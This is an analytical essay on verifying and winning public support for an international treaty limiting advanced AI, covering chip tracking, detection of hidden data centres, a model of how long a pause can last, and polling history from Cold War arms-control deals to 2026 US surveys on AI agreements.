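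Tracking new chips is harder, but it helps a lot that very few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces nearly all the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory those processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data center. If tracking failed, the treaty's members could stop production.

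Without such a system, chips can be smuggled on a large scale. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025 despite US export controls. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) calculates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total ended up there.

Skeptics can fairly say that governments have already lost track of enough chips for a large secret project. But the smugglers were evading rules that the United States imposed on China, and under a treaty China would have agreed to declare its chips and admit inspectors. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) examines enforcing export controls with location checks, which would help regulators work out where a chip is. These checks would be less useful against a determined government because, as Scher and colleagues point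 out, the owner of a hidden chip could refuse to install the necessary software.

How hard it is to find hidden chips depends mostly on the size of the site. The table shows what a satellite could see, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The last column shows the calculated time each site would take to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations, assuming each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

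| Computing power, in H100s | What gives the site away | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Large cooling towers or water chillers, unusual on such a small building | 3 days |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers, which hospitals and hotels also have | 1 month |
| 100 | Almost nothing, since it fits in a 12-meter container | 9½ months |
| 16 | Nothing | 5 years |

In a test, a program that searches satellite images for data centers found every site that drew more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power needed for 10,000 H100s, but missed all the smaller ones. So a site that satellites would probably miss could break the draft treaty's limit within weeks. But Scher and colleagues deliberately set that limit below the size of leading models from 2025, so breaking it is a long way from building superintelligence. A government trying to overtake others would presumably want a much larger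 site, or many small ones.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a government might succeed in hiding even a large site, with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. Electricity records are of limited help in finding such sites, because aluminum smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power all day.

Public records don't show who owns many advanced AI chips, so a large number could be hidden. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million of these chips and could trace 15.7 million to the company that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, is more optimistic. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports his estimate that about 99% of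 the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centers that governments could declare. By Epoch's count, however, the remaining 1% would be roughly 200,000 chips.

Spies and whistleblowers could find what satellites miss. A secret project needs engineers, suppliers and construction workers, any of whom might talk. If a cheater spread its training across many small sites, a search for big buildings would fail, but Baker and colleagues note that whistleblower programs could still work. Intelligence agencies may also have better methods than public researchers know about, though outsiders can't say how much better.

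Limits on research are probably the hardest part of a treaty to verify. Each year, developers need only about a third as much computing as the year before to reach the same level of capability, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues use. A result that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years and 370 in three, so the site would no longer be large enough for satellites to spot. This is why the draft treaty restricts research as well as chips.

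But a new algorithm gives off no heat for inspectors to detect, so they would have to interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and keep track of the thousands or tens of thousands of people who have the necessary skills. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 promising ways to check on research, including ways to find covert projects. It is encouraging that there are so many options, but they do not yet form a tested system.

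Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge other gaps. Their figure of 10,000 H100s comes from a single analysis. They leave out ordinary gaming chips, don't work out how China and the United States would check each other's enforcement, and don't cover what happens after someone detects a violation.

Nobody has measured the chance of catching a major violation, so the 80% in the payoff example could be too high or too low. The evidence indicates only that inspectors would probably find a huge secret data center, especially if its owner did not hide it well, and would probably miss a small one. A treaty is therefore easier to verify while dangerous AI still needs a huge data center.

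### Would they find it in time?

Detecting cheating helps only if the honest side can still catch up. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models how long it could still do so in a pause between a leading country and one six months behind.

Although the follower is six months behind, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position, because it initially gets about 81% of its progress by learning from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes. That gives the leader a year to detect and respond to any cheating. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret program could move faster the later it started. If it started after two years, the follower could catch up in 5.7 months.

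As the time to respond shrinks, each side has to pay for more monitoring to deter the other. Gan finds that the agreement stops being worth the cost after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend that period to about 32 months, and doubling it would make the agreement unworkable from the start. If the follower had as many chips as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

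These dates depend on assumed values, so they aren't forecasts. The mechanism is more convincing than the numbers, and it gives skeptics a better argument than the claim that China will cheat. A treaty could begin with good verification and slowly become unsafe even if inspectors stayed just as skilled. In the first payoff example, if the inspectors' chance of catching a cheat in time fell from 80% to 50%, the trust needed would rise from 29% to 50%.

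By the same mechanism, a treaty might last longer if its members limited the number of new chips, or if they worked on safety during the pause so that each gained more by continuing it. In Gan's example, safety research that both countries carry out and verify extends the agreement to about 25 months, which is still less than half of the five-year pause the AI Futures Project has proposed.

### Why is a treaty different from slowing down alone?

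A country that slows AI development alone commits to doing so whatever its rival does, but under a conditional treaty, each country holds back only while the others do and can resume if it catches one of them cheating. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that such a treaty could work without trust, as long as each side is confident that the other is also holding back.

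Slowing down alone would gain little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused without global enforcement, somebody else might overtake them in a couple of years. Gan's figure for a single country is longer, at 12 months, but the follower still eventually catches up.

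The condition changes the rival's choice too. Return to the case in which racing alone pays 12 and there is no risk of catastrophe, where no amount of trust was enough. If inspectors catch either side in time in 80% of cases, and a country that is caught ends up in an ordinary race worth 0, then cheating on a partner that complies pays

0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 0 = 2.4

while complying pays 10. The home country should now accept the treaty if it thinks its rival is at least about 21% likely to comply. The rival has the same reason to comply, which should make the home country more confident still. But the inspectors have to watch both countries. If they watched only the rival, the home country would still do better by cheating.

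In much of the public argument, people overlook the difference between a moratorium by one country and a treaty. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute's warning that a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China." The institute was responding to a statement that called for a prohibition on superintelligence and did not limit it to one country. The warning applies to a treaty only if China can cheat without anyone noticing in time, because the side that complied would then be slowing down alone without knowing it.

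A conditional treaty can fail even when cheating would be easy to detect. In both the payoff example and Gan's model, if each country expects the other to race, both will race. A government might also hesitate to act on ambiguous evidence, since a mistaken accusation would restart the race it signed the treaty to avoid.

### Who would control the enforcers?

The draft treaty would need considerable power over ordinary computing and research. Its limit of 16 H100s would cover many university laboratories and startups. Inspectors would have continuing access to data centers, and governments would track researchers and decide which subjects they could study. People who already fear that Washington would abuse a licensing system have more to fear from a treaty, because American voters can't remove the Chinese members of an executive council. Vitalik Buterin's worry that AI safety could put the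 technology under a single authority also applies more strongly to a global treaty than to a national law.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse centralized chips and the monitoring of researchers, but argue that racing to build superintelligence is worse for freedom. If a company succeeds in building one that obeys its owner, they think perhaps one to ten people would control it, with little to stop them from holding power permanently. To limit abuse of the treaty, they suggest narrow legal authority, transparency and control by several countries. Their draft also relies heavily on the United States and China using their own intelligence agencies to check on each other, which makes it less of a world government than it first appears.

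The comparison is persuasive if obedient superintelligence is close. It is weaker if superintelligence is decades away or impossible, because people would then live under the monitoring for years before it prevented any concentration of power, if it ever did. Transparency and narrow powers are also easier to write into a treaty than to enforce inside China.

Under Kokotajlo's plan, each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked what they were doing, with no single global regulator. If the deal collapsed, each side could use kill switches to destroy the computing power its rival had built since signing. Alternatively, each country could put its new data centers in a third country, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so the other side could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war.

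This removes the central authority, but each government would have to let its main rival switch off much of its computing. People who oppose a world regulator to protect liberty might accept that, but those who oppose it because they distrust China probably wouldn't.

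## How did distrust affect support for earlier arms-control deals?

Americans have repeatedly supported arms-control deals with governments they expected to cheat. Doubts about the other government lowered support, but in one 2015 survey about half of the people who doubted Iran still wanted a deal with it. Doubts about the American president who made a deal also lowered support, and researchers have measured this second effect better.

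### The nuclear freeze

In the early 1980s, the freeze movement called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement* records that 30% of American voters considered the idea in 1982 referendums in ten states and 37 cities and counties. New Jersey's ballot question, which asked about a "mutual" freeze, passed in every county.

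Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* (1983) reports a poll about an agreement for "an immediate, verifiable freeze." Non-evangelicals favored it by 75% to 16%, and evangelicals by 60% to 18%. But 76% of evangelicals, and a similar share of the general public, did not believe the Soviets would agree to on-site inspection, which a verifiable freeze would require.

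At least 36% of evangelicals, or 60% of those who supported the freeze, must therefore have favored a verifiable freeze while doubting that the Soviets would allow verification. If other Americans were equally doubtful, at least 51% of them held both views.

These people were not necessarily contradicting themselves. The freeze described in the question included verification, so supporters who thought the Soviets would refuse inspectors may have expected no freeze to happen, rather than expecting the Soviets to sign one and cheat. *Christianity Today* suggests that some evangelicals were only describing what they would like under ideal conditions.

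Support was much lower when the terms sounded unequal. In a 1982 New York Times/CBS poll, 72% supported a nuclear freeze at existing levels, but only 30% would support one that gave the Soviets a nuclear advantage, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage*. Opponents of the freeze used such results. Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982), published the day after the largest round of freeze referendums, argued that Americans had consistently opposed any deal that left them inferior or relied on the Soviets to police themselves.

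Tom Smith, who did not oppose the freeze, came to a similar view in *American Attitudes Toward the Soviet Union and Communism*, a review of decades of polls. He found strong support for reducing arms, provided the reductions were equitable and verifiable. Fear of war probably explains why people who disliked the Soviets wanted a deal at all. *Public mood*, a 1984 article in *Foreign Affairs*, reports that the public opposed communism but believed the United States could neither win nor survive a nuclear war.

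### SALT II

President Jimmy Carter had already discovered that support for arms control does not guarantee support for a particular treaty. SALT II, which he signed with the Soviet Union in June 1979, set equal limits on each side's long-range missiles and bombers. Platt (1982), in *The Politics of Arms Control and the Strategic Balance*, collected polls from before and after the signing. In March 1977, 77% of Americans told Harris they favored a new agreement to "limit the number of nuclear warheads and missiles they can deploy." NBC News and the Associated Press later asked about "this new SALT agreement":

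| 1979 | Favor | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 72% | 19% | 8% |
| July | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| September | 43% | 50% | 7% |

Opponents appealed to distrust. In *The United States and SALT* (1979), a broadcast in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, one speaker claimed that the Soviets had violated nearly all of 27 summit agreements. Smith attributes the reversal to publicity about Senate opposition and to an uproar over a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba.

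The brigade can't explain most of the fall, because 22 of the 29 points were lost by July, before the uproar began. Americans' general view of Soviet aims didn't worsen that year either. In a Roper poll included in Smith's review, 57% said in June 1978 that Russia sought global domination, with or without a major war, and 55% said so in October and November 1979. Most Americans seem to have distrusted the Soviets just as much when they favored the treaty as when they turned against it. The share who thought Russia sought domination jumped to 73% in February 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but by then Carter had given up on ratification.

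Roper asked about Soviet ambitions, so its question would have missed a growing belief that the Soviets would break this particular treaty. Other changes are easier to see. Many people had known almost nothing about the talks, and a third of those Roper interviewed in 1977 had never heard of SALT. Americans were also becoming less interested in matching the Soviets. In July 1978, more people thought the United States needed to be as strong as the Soviet Union than thought it needed to be stronger, but by October 1979, 49% wanted it to be stronger and 43% wanted it to be equal.

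Platt puts much of the blame for weak support for SALT II on Carter. His administration presented the treaty as a modest step toward a better one, which drew attention to its flaws and gave even supporters of arms control little reason to fight for it. Smith adds that the public tended to think Carter was too soft on the Soviets.

Two Harris polls from late 1980 fit this explanation. In one, 83% agreed that it was vital for the two countries to reach an agreement on nuclear arms. In the other, 64% agreed with the newly elected Ronald Reagan that the US should scrap SALT II and restart negotiations. Platt cautions that some of the 64% may just have been rallying behind a new president. Even so, most Americans wanted an agreement with a government they distrusted, and were ready to let a tougher president negotiate it.

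### The INF treaty

In December 1987, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) treaty, which banned a class of ground-launched missiles. The Los Angeles Times' *Americans Look More Favorably on Soviets* found strong support for the treaty that month, but continued wariness about relations with Moscow. Approval of Reagan's handling of the Soviets rose from 37% in the spring of 1983 to 57% in June 1987 and 70% in March 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Poll Finds 70% of Americans Endorse Reagan’s Handling of Soviet Policy*.

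Many Americans remained suspicious of Gorbachev. In *Public Opinion About Arms Control*, the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly reported a poll from his time in power. In it, 60% thought he was using arms control to lock in a Soviet advantage, while 29% disagreed, and 74% said the United States should not sign an agreement if the Soviets refused its verification procedures. Schlafly opposed arms treaties and had reason to pick the answers that showed the most distrust. Still, Reagan could meet the demand for verification, since the treaty he signed provided for inspections.

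By 2019, the US government had accused Russia of violating the INF treaty. The University of Maryland surveyed 1,131 registered voters from January 7 to February 1 of that year about whether to leave the treaty, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Overwhelming majority believe U.S. should remain in controversial arms accord*. In the questionnaire (Program for Public Consultation, 2019), respondents were told that the United States and Russia each accused the other of violations and that both denied it. They were then given an argument for withdrawal, which included the sentence "We cannot let Russia cheat without consequences," and an argument against it.

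Two-thirds of Americans nevertheless opposed withdrawing from the INF Treaty and preferred to settle the dispute through diplomacy, according to The American Conservative's *Two-Thirds of Americans Want to Keep the INF Treaty*. Among Republicans, 55% took this view, even though a Republican president was withdrawing from the treaty. Steven Kull, who directed the survey, told CISSM, the University of Maryland's security-studies center, that concerns about Russian cheating were substantial but not strong enough to override support for the treaty.

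Kull's respondents had read a briefing and considered both sides, which few voters do. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs found that Republicans backed the withdrawal, although 90% of them also wanted a US-Russian agreement to limit nuclear weapons, about the same share as among Democrats. It concluded that Republicans who wanted to leave were following a Republican president. The briefing may have weakened that loyalty by giving people another basis for their opinion.

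### The Iran deal

In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its uranium enrichment in return for relief from economic sanctions. Polls on this deal are the closest parallel to the mix of support and distrust in public opinion on AI treaties, because several pollsters asked the same people whether they supported the deal and whether they thought it would work.

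Before the negotiations ended, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2015) found that 29% of Americans were confident that an agreement would keep Iran from developing nuclear weapons for ten years, while 69% were not. Among supporters of the deal, 42% were confident, compared with 9% of opponents.

Those numbers are enough to estimate how many people supported a deal they expected to fail. Let s be the share of adults who supported it, and treat everyone else as an opponent. Then

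0.42s + 0.09(1 − s) = 0.29

which makes s about 61%. Since 58% of supporters were not confident, roughly 35% of all adults supported the deal without being confident that it would work. The same figures can be turned around:

| | Supported the deal |
|---|---|
| Confident that it would work | about 88% |
| Not confident | about 50% |

Confidence was clearly associated with support, but half of the doubters still favored the deal. Some may have thought a deal with a 30% chance of success was better than no deal, or than a war. The 38-point gap probably exaggerates the effect of doubt, because people who disliked the deal for other reasons, such as their opinion of President Obama, would also have tended to say it wouldn't work.

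Only some polls found majority support for the final agreement. In July, a Cato Institute (2015) poll described the exchange of sanctions relief for an end to Iran's nuclear program and found 58% in favor and 40% opposed. In the same poll, 52% thought the deal was unlikely to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. Daoud (2015), in *Most Americans Not Confident Deal Will Prevent Iran From Obtaining Nuclear Weapon*, reported a Washington Post-ABC poll in which 64% doubted that it would.

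Pew found the opposite balance that month. The Forward's *48% of Americans Disapprove of Iran Nuclear Deal* reported that among the 79% of Americans who had heard about the agreement, 38% approved and 48% disapproved. One reason for the difference may be that people following the news had also heard attacks on the deal, while Cato's respondents had just read a short summary. The gap resembles the one between support for arms control in principle and support for SALT II.

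Pew Research Center also found that only 26% had at least a fair amount of confidence that Iran's leaders would keep the agreement, while 45% had that much confidence in the ability of the United States and international agencies to monitor them. At least 19% therefore trusted the monitors but not Iran's leaders. For them, verification could make up for distrust of Iran, as in the payoff example for an AI treaty.

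Pew Research Center's *Support for Iran Nuclear Agreement Falls* (2015) found that by September support for the deal had fallen across most demographic groups, but confidence in the monitors had hardly changed. Among Republicans, the share with no confidence at all in Iran's leaders rose from 56% to 67%. As with SALT II, the deal lost supporters during a fierce political fight, and a general loss of faith in verification doesn't explain the decline.

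### Does mentioning inspectors help?

In a September 2015 experiment on verification, the *Washington Post* asked each half of a sample a different version of a question about lifting sanctions in exchange for Iran agreeing not to produce nuclear weapons. One version added that international inspectors would monitor Iran's facilities and that sanctions would return if Iran broke the agreement. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, 51% supported the deal and 41% opposed it when the question included these details, compared with 45% and 44% when it did not.

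If each version went to about 500 people, a common size for such a test, a 6-point difference in support is about as large as chance alone might produce. The experiment also changed two things at once, so we can't tell whether people cared more about inspectors or about punishment. iMediaEthics (2015) had used nearly the same description in August, with 519 people, and found 44% support and 40% opposition. An assurance about verification may win over a few people, but these results don't suggest that it changes opinion much.

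One reason may be that people don't believe the assurance. The *Post* could tell respondents that inspectors would monitor Iran, but it couldn't convince them that the inspectors would succeed.

### Does it matter who makes the deal?

Distrust of one's own negotiator can make a deal look worse even if nothing about the other country changes. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, explain how with a formal model, which they then compare with the history of four treaties. They call politicians who put more weight on military strength hawks, and those readier to cut it doves. The model has four main steps:

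1. The president knows whether the other country can be trusted to carry out a deal. Most senators don't.
2. A hawkish president wants to cut weapons only if the other country will cut them too, so the president's signature tells senators that the deal is safe.
3. A very dovish president would like to cut weapons anyway, and might sign even if the other country were going to cheat. The signature then tells senators little.
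4. A hawkish senator who knows the facts can reassure the others by endorsing the deal, but can demand something in return.

A simplified calculation shows what is at stake. Let q be a senator's initial estimate of the chance that the other country will comply, and let r be the chance that this president would sign a deal with a country that was going to cheat. If the president would always sign a safe deal, the senator's estimate after the signing should be

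q / (q + (1 − q)r)

Suppose q is 60% and the senator wants to be 75% sure before voting yes. If a hawk would never sign with a cheater, r is zero and the hawk's signature raises the estimate to 100%. If a dove would sign either way, r is 1 and the estimate stays at 60%. The senator starts with the same trust in the foreign government in both cases, but supports only the hawk's deal.

Kreps and colleagues use the term "ratification premium" for the concessions a president makes to win a hawkish expert's endorsement of a treaty. Other senators can learn from the endorsement even if they know about the concessions, because a hawkish expert would demand more to endorse an unsafe deal. In 1979 Senator Sam Nunn offered to support SALT II if President Carter raised defense spending by 4% to 5% a year after inflation. Carter had asked for 3%. He resisted, then announced about 4% on December 12. Kreps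 and colleagues think he was close to winning ratification when the Soviets invaded Afghanistan two weeks later.

Their record of Senate votes shows how much easier recent Republican presidents have found it:

| Treaty and year of signing | Signed by | Senate vote | Republicans in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Nixon (R) | 88–2 | 100% |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter (D) | None | |
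| INF, 1987 | Reagan (R) | 93–5 | 91% |
| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1996 | Clinton (D) | 48–51 | 7% |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | G. W. Bush (R) | 94–0 | 100% |
| New START, 2010 | Obama (D) | 71–26 | 32% |

The pattern does not always hold, since 76% of Republican senators who voted on President Kennedy's test ban in 1963 supported it. It could also come from partisanship. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that a senator who distrusts a dove's judgment would vote the same way as one who wants to deny the other party a victory. Their theory also leaves out voters, which is reasonable because few were paying attention. Just before the vote on New START, 83% of Americans had heard little or nothing about it.

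In one experiment in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks 2019), conducted in April and May 2017, 1,200 US citizens read about an imaginary president in 2027 who faced a tense rivalry with China in the Arctic. The researchers randomly described the president as a hawk or a dove and, separately, as a Democrat or a Republican, so they could distinguish the effect of hawkishness from that of party. Half the respondents read that the president had withdrawn troops and canceled military exercises, while the others read that the president had left things as they were.

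In an article about the experiment, Mattes and Weeks reported that the peace gesture raised disapproval by 35 points for a dove and 12 for a hawk, a 23-point advantage for the hawk. With about 300 people in each of the four groups, the margin of error on that difference would be around 11 points before any weighting, so the advantage is real but could be anywhere from roughly 12 to 34 points. Respondents were more confident that a hawk's gesture served the national interest, and they saw a hawk who made peace as a moderate.

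The researchers then told respondents how China had reacted. When China took advantage of the gesture, both kinds of president lost approval, but the dove lost more. When China responded with friendship, the hawk gained approval but the dove still lost some, so being right about China did not fully free the dove from suspicion.

The experiment is only a rough guide to how voters would react to a treaty. Its president made a concession without getting a promise or an inspection in return, and voters may be more forgiving of a dove who gets a signed agreement. The hawk's advantage also depends on people seeing the president as a careful hawk. Mattes and Weeks thought in 2018 that this advantage might help Trump in his talks with North Korea, but Kreps and her coauthors were skeptical.

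The Iran polls contain hints of the same effect. Support in Cato's survey was slightly lower when the question described the deal as one between Iran and "the Obama administration." In September 2015, 64% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans had confidence in the American and international monitors. Both groups were judging the same monitors, so much of the gap probably reflects their opinions of Obama. NBC News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Don't Trust Iran on Nuclear Deal* (2015) reports that 68% thought Iran was unlikely to follow the rules, but that more people trusted Obama than trusted the Republicans in Congress, by 54% to 42%.

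### Which kind of distrust has the better-measured effect?

Researchers have better evidence about distrust of one's own leader than about distrust of the other country, because Mattes and Weeks assigned the leader's reputation at random. Evidence about distrust of the other country in real agreements is mostly correlational, such as the gap in support for the Iran deal between confident and doubtful Americans. The *Post* experiment varied inspectors and sanctions rather than Iran's trustworthiness. Political scientists have also varied how trustworthy a rival seems, but usually in scenarios about one-sided military gestures. These studies don't show which kind of distrust has the larger effect.

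General distrust of foreign countries matters too, though its effect on arms deals is less clear. Brewer, Gross and colleagues (2004), in *International Trust and Public Opinion About World Affairs*, interviewed one group of Americans twice and a separate sample once. They found that Americans hold stable and mostly pessimistic beliefs about whether the United States can trust other nations. These beliefs helped predict whether someone wanted the country to play an active role in the world rather than isolate itself, saw particular countries as threatening, and favored military action against Iraq. The study was not an experiment, and the authors allow for other interpretations.

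Distrust of the government at home and distrust of other countries are also connected. Brewer, Aday and Gross (2005), in *Do Americans Trust Other Nations?*, followed the same people from 2001 to 2002, as trust in other countries fell. Their trust in other people and in the U.S. political system helped predict how their trust in other nations changed. Americans who have lost faith in their own government may therefore become more suspicious of foreign governments too, which would make it hard to tell which kind of distrust turned them against a treaty.

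### How far does the comparison reach?

Much of the past support for arms control depended on verification, and inspectors can count missiles, bombers and test sites far more easily than they can find a hidden copy of a model or a new training method. Americans who wanted a "verifiable" freeze could picture what inspectors would look for. Supporters of an AI treaty can also put "verifiable" in a poll question, but opponents would have more room to dispute that claim once a treaty was drafted. Support for SALT II fell sharply after opponents had an actual text to criticize.

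Governments also owned the weapons that these deals limited, whereas private companies build most advanced AI. Under an AI treaty, an American president would have to make American companies obey as well as watch China. A voter might therefore trust the president to bargain with Beijing but doubt that the government would stand up to companies at home, a concern that hardly came up with SALT II or the Iran deal.

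Concessions to skeptical senators may also be harder to make for an AI treaty than for SALT II. Carter could offer Nunn more defense spending because SALT II did not restrict most of the military budget, and the Soviets did not seem to object. Kreps and colleagues assume in their model that such concessions won't make the other country back out. But if senators demanded more computing power for military AI in return for limiting civilian models, China might reasonably decide that the treaty no longer limited very much.

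## How much public support do international AI agreements have?

Between about half and nearly eight in ten Americans support international agreements on AI, depending on the poll. Support is highest when pollsters ask about a treaty without offering an alternative, and lowest when people have to choose between working with other countries and keeping American control. No published US poll appears to have asked the same people whether they want an AI treaty with China and whether they expect China to keep it.

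Reported support varies partly because pollsters mean different things by "international." The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked about treaties in *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds* (2026). The AI Policy Institute, Fox News (2026) and Fathom's *AI Governance* asked about looser forms of cooperation without naming the partners, so one person could picture Britain and Japan while another pictured the whole world, including China. Fathom's question was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

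| Pollster and date | Proposal | Other parties | In favor | Against, or for the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program for Public Consultation, summer 2025 | Treaty banning autonomous weapons | Worldwide, with a UN agency to enforce it | 74% | At most 26% |
| Program for Public Consultation, February 2026 | Treaty regulating large-scale AI | Unspecified | 77% | At most 23% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Shared safety standards | Unspecified | 55% | 26% |
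| Fox News, May 2026 | Coordinate AI regulation, or act independently | Unspecified | 51% | 49% |
| Fathom, spring 2026 | Coordinate on AGI, or keep full US control | Unspecified | 49% | 41% |

### Support after hearing the objections

From July 30 to August 7, 2025, the Maryland program surveyed 1,202 adults about lethal autonomous weapons, which use AI to fire on targets without human control. Respondents read a briefing, rated arguments on both sides, and then said whether the United States should work toward a treaty banning the weapons. The treaty would put a UN agency in charge of monitoring and enforcement, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). Experts from each side of the debate reviewed the material to check that it was balanced and used the strongest arguments being made.

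Between 60% and 64% of respondents found the opponents' arguments convincing, including the argument that limits on the United States and its allies could give the upper hand to enemies that decide to use such weapons. More respondents, 74% to 81%, found the supporters' arguments convincing, including the argument that the risk of the weapons getting out of control is too high. The US government opposes a ban, but in the end 74% of respondents favored the treaty, with little difference between Republicans (75%) and Democrats (77%).

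Since 60% of adults found the upper-hand argument convincing and 74% favored the treaty, at least 34% (60 + 74 − 100) must have favored the treaty despite finding the argument convincing. That is at least 57% of the people the argument convinced.

The Maryland respondents had already heard the objection, and most of them agreed that it had some merit. Their 74% support is therefore a better guide to how a treaty might fare in public debate than 74% support on a question that presented no objections.

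This is still an easy test for public support to pass. "Convincing" is a low bar, since at least 34% of respondents found arguments on both sides convincing. The program reports support only after respondents have seen the arguments, so nobody can tell how many supporters the objections turned away. In a real debate, the arguments also come from politicians whom people already like or dislike, which is how SALT II lost its majority support.

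The survey also gives only indirect evidence of whether respondents expected countries to comply. An enemy that "decides to use" the weapons might have refused to sign the treaty, or signed it and cheated. For respondents who trust the UN, the enforcement agency would already have eased some of the worry about cheating.

Making a proposal international does not seem to have reduced support much in this survey. The program also tested five domestic proposals, such as government tests for AI that makes important decisions about people, and between 74% and 80% of respondents supported them. But the treaty concerned killer robots, while the domestic proposals concerned things like loan decisions and faked videos, so the difference in subject could be hiding a drop in support.

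Support for the weapons treaty had been higher in March 2024, at 81%. Support for each domestic proposal changed by no more than 4 points over the same period, so a general decline in support for AI regulation doesn't explain the fall.

The program surveyed 2,509 adults nationwide on the subject again in February 2026. It found that 79% favored a treaty banning autonomous weapons and 77% favored one regulating "large-scale AI programs," including 82% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans. The second treaty is closer to what people who fear advanced AI want, though "large-scale" could cover anything from a chatbot to a system that designs weapons.

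The apparent recovery from 74% to 79% on weapons may not reflect a change in opinion. The program describes briefings and opposing arguments only for its earlier surveys, and the wording it published in 2026 doesn't mention a UN agency. It also chose questions about proposals that both parties had previously supported, so bipartisan agreement is less surprising.

Between May 27 and June 25, 2026, the program asked 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts about the same proposals. Support for the treaty on large-scale AI ranged from 70% to 84%, and among Republicans it never fell below 63%. In the same series of surveys, people estimated on average that federal elected officials, who would have to negotiate and ratify any treaty, make the decision most Americans would make just 35% of the time.

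All of the Maryland samples came from opt-in panels. Pew's tests suggest an error of around 6 points for such samples. An error that size would still leave 77% support as a majority, but it could explain most of the year-to-year differences.

### Standards shared with other countries

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked voters about working with other countries on shared safety standards, "similar to international agreements on nuclear technology or aviation safety." It also asked them similar questions about domestic rules, so their support for the two can be compared. The institute gave voters an argument for and an argument against each proposal below.

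| Proposal | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before release | 71% | 13% |
| Cybersecurity rules for AI developers | 70% | 14% |
| Protection for whistleblowers at AI companies | 69% | 14% |
| Formal government review before release | 65% | 19% |
| Export controls on AI for China, Russia and other adversaries | 64% | 16% |
| Government testing for national-security risks | 59% | 23% |
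| Shared safety standards with other countries | 55% | 26% |

The international proposal had the least support and the most opposition. Its 4-point gap with government testing could be due to chance, but its gaps of 9 points or more with the other proposals are too large for that. Still, 68% of voters who gave an opinion were in favor, compared with about 85% for safety tests.

Differences in the arguments against the proposals probably explain some of the gap. Critics of the domestic rules mostly complained of cost, delay and government power. Critics of the shared standards said that agreements could give foreign governments influence over US companies and slow progress "while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions." Voters therefore weighed competition with countries like China when judging the shared standards, but not when judging most of the domestic rules.

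The institute labels this question "Coordinate with allies on standards" in its summary chart, but the question's wording was "other countries," and only the supporters' argument mentioned allies. In the opponents' argument, China carries on without restrictions, which would make sense only if China stayed outside the agreement or ignored it. Voters who noticed this were probably judging a deal among friendly countries. The 55% is weak evidence of how many voters would support a treaty that binds China, and it doesn't separately measure support for an agreement limited to allies.

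Republicans supported shared standards by 49% to 33%, Democrats by 55% to 28% and independents by 60% to 16%. With about 340 people in each party, the 6-point gap in support between Republicans and Democrats is weak evidence of a real difference. Republicans were much more likely to support export controls to keep technology away from China (72%) than shared standards (49%).

### When the alternative is American control

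A Fox News poll asked voters to choose between coordinating AI regulation with other countries and acting independently, and the two options tied. The poll surveyed 1,002 registered voters, drawn at random from a national voter file, from May 15 to 18, 2026. About six in ten Democrats chose coordination, about six in ten Republicans chose independence, and independents split evenly. Age mattered less than party, though voters over 65 favored coordination by 54% to 45%.

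More than half of the voters who chose independence also called AI regulation urgent. Since 77% of all voters polled called it urgent, at least 26% of those polled must have held that view and also preferred to act alone.

The Fox result is also compatible with the Maryland one. If 78% of Republicans would favor a treaty on large-scale AI and 60% would rather the United States act independently, at least 38% hold both opinions. These people might accept a proposed treaty but would choose an alternative if they had one. A senator would think a treaty was politically safe after reading only the Maryland survey, but would expect a fight with Republican voters after reading only the Fox poll.

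Fathom found a similar split in spring 2026. In its survey, 83% favored slowing AGI until people understand the risks better, but when asked to choose between international coordination on AGI and full US control of the country's AI path, 49% chose coordination and 41% chose control. Republicans were the only group that preferred control. According to Fathom's summary of the survey, support for coordination "drops sharply" once people hear that the United States would cede some control.

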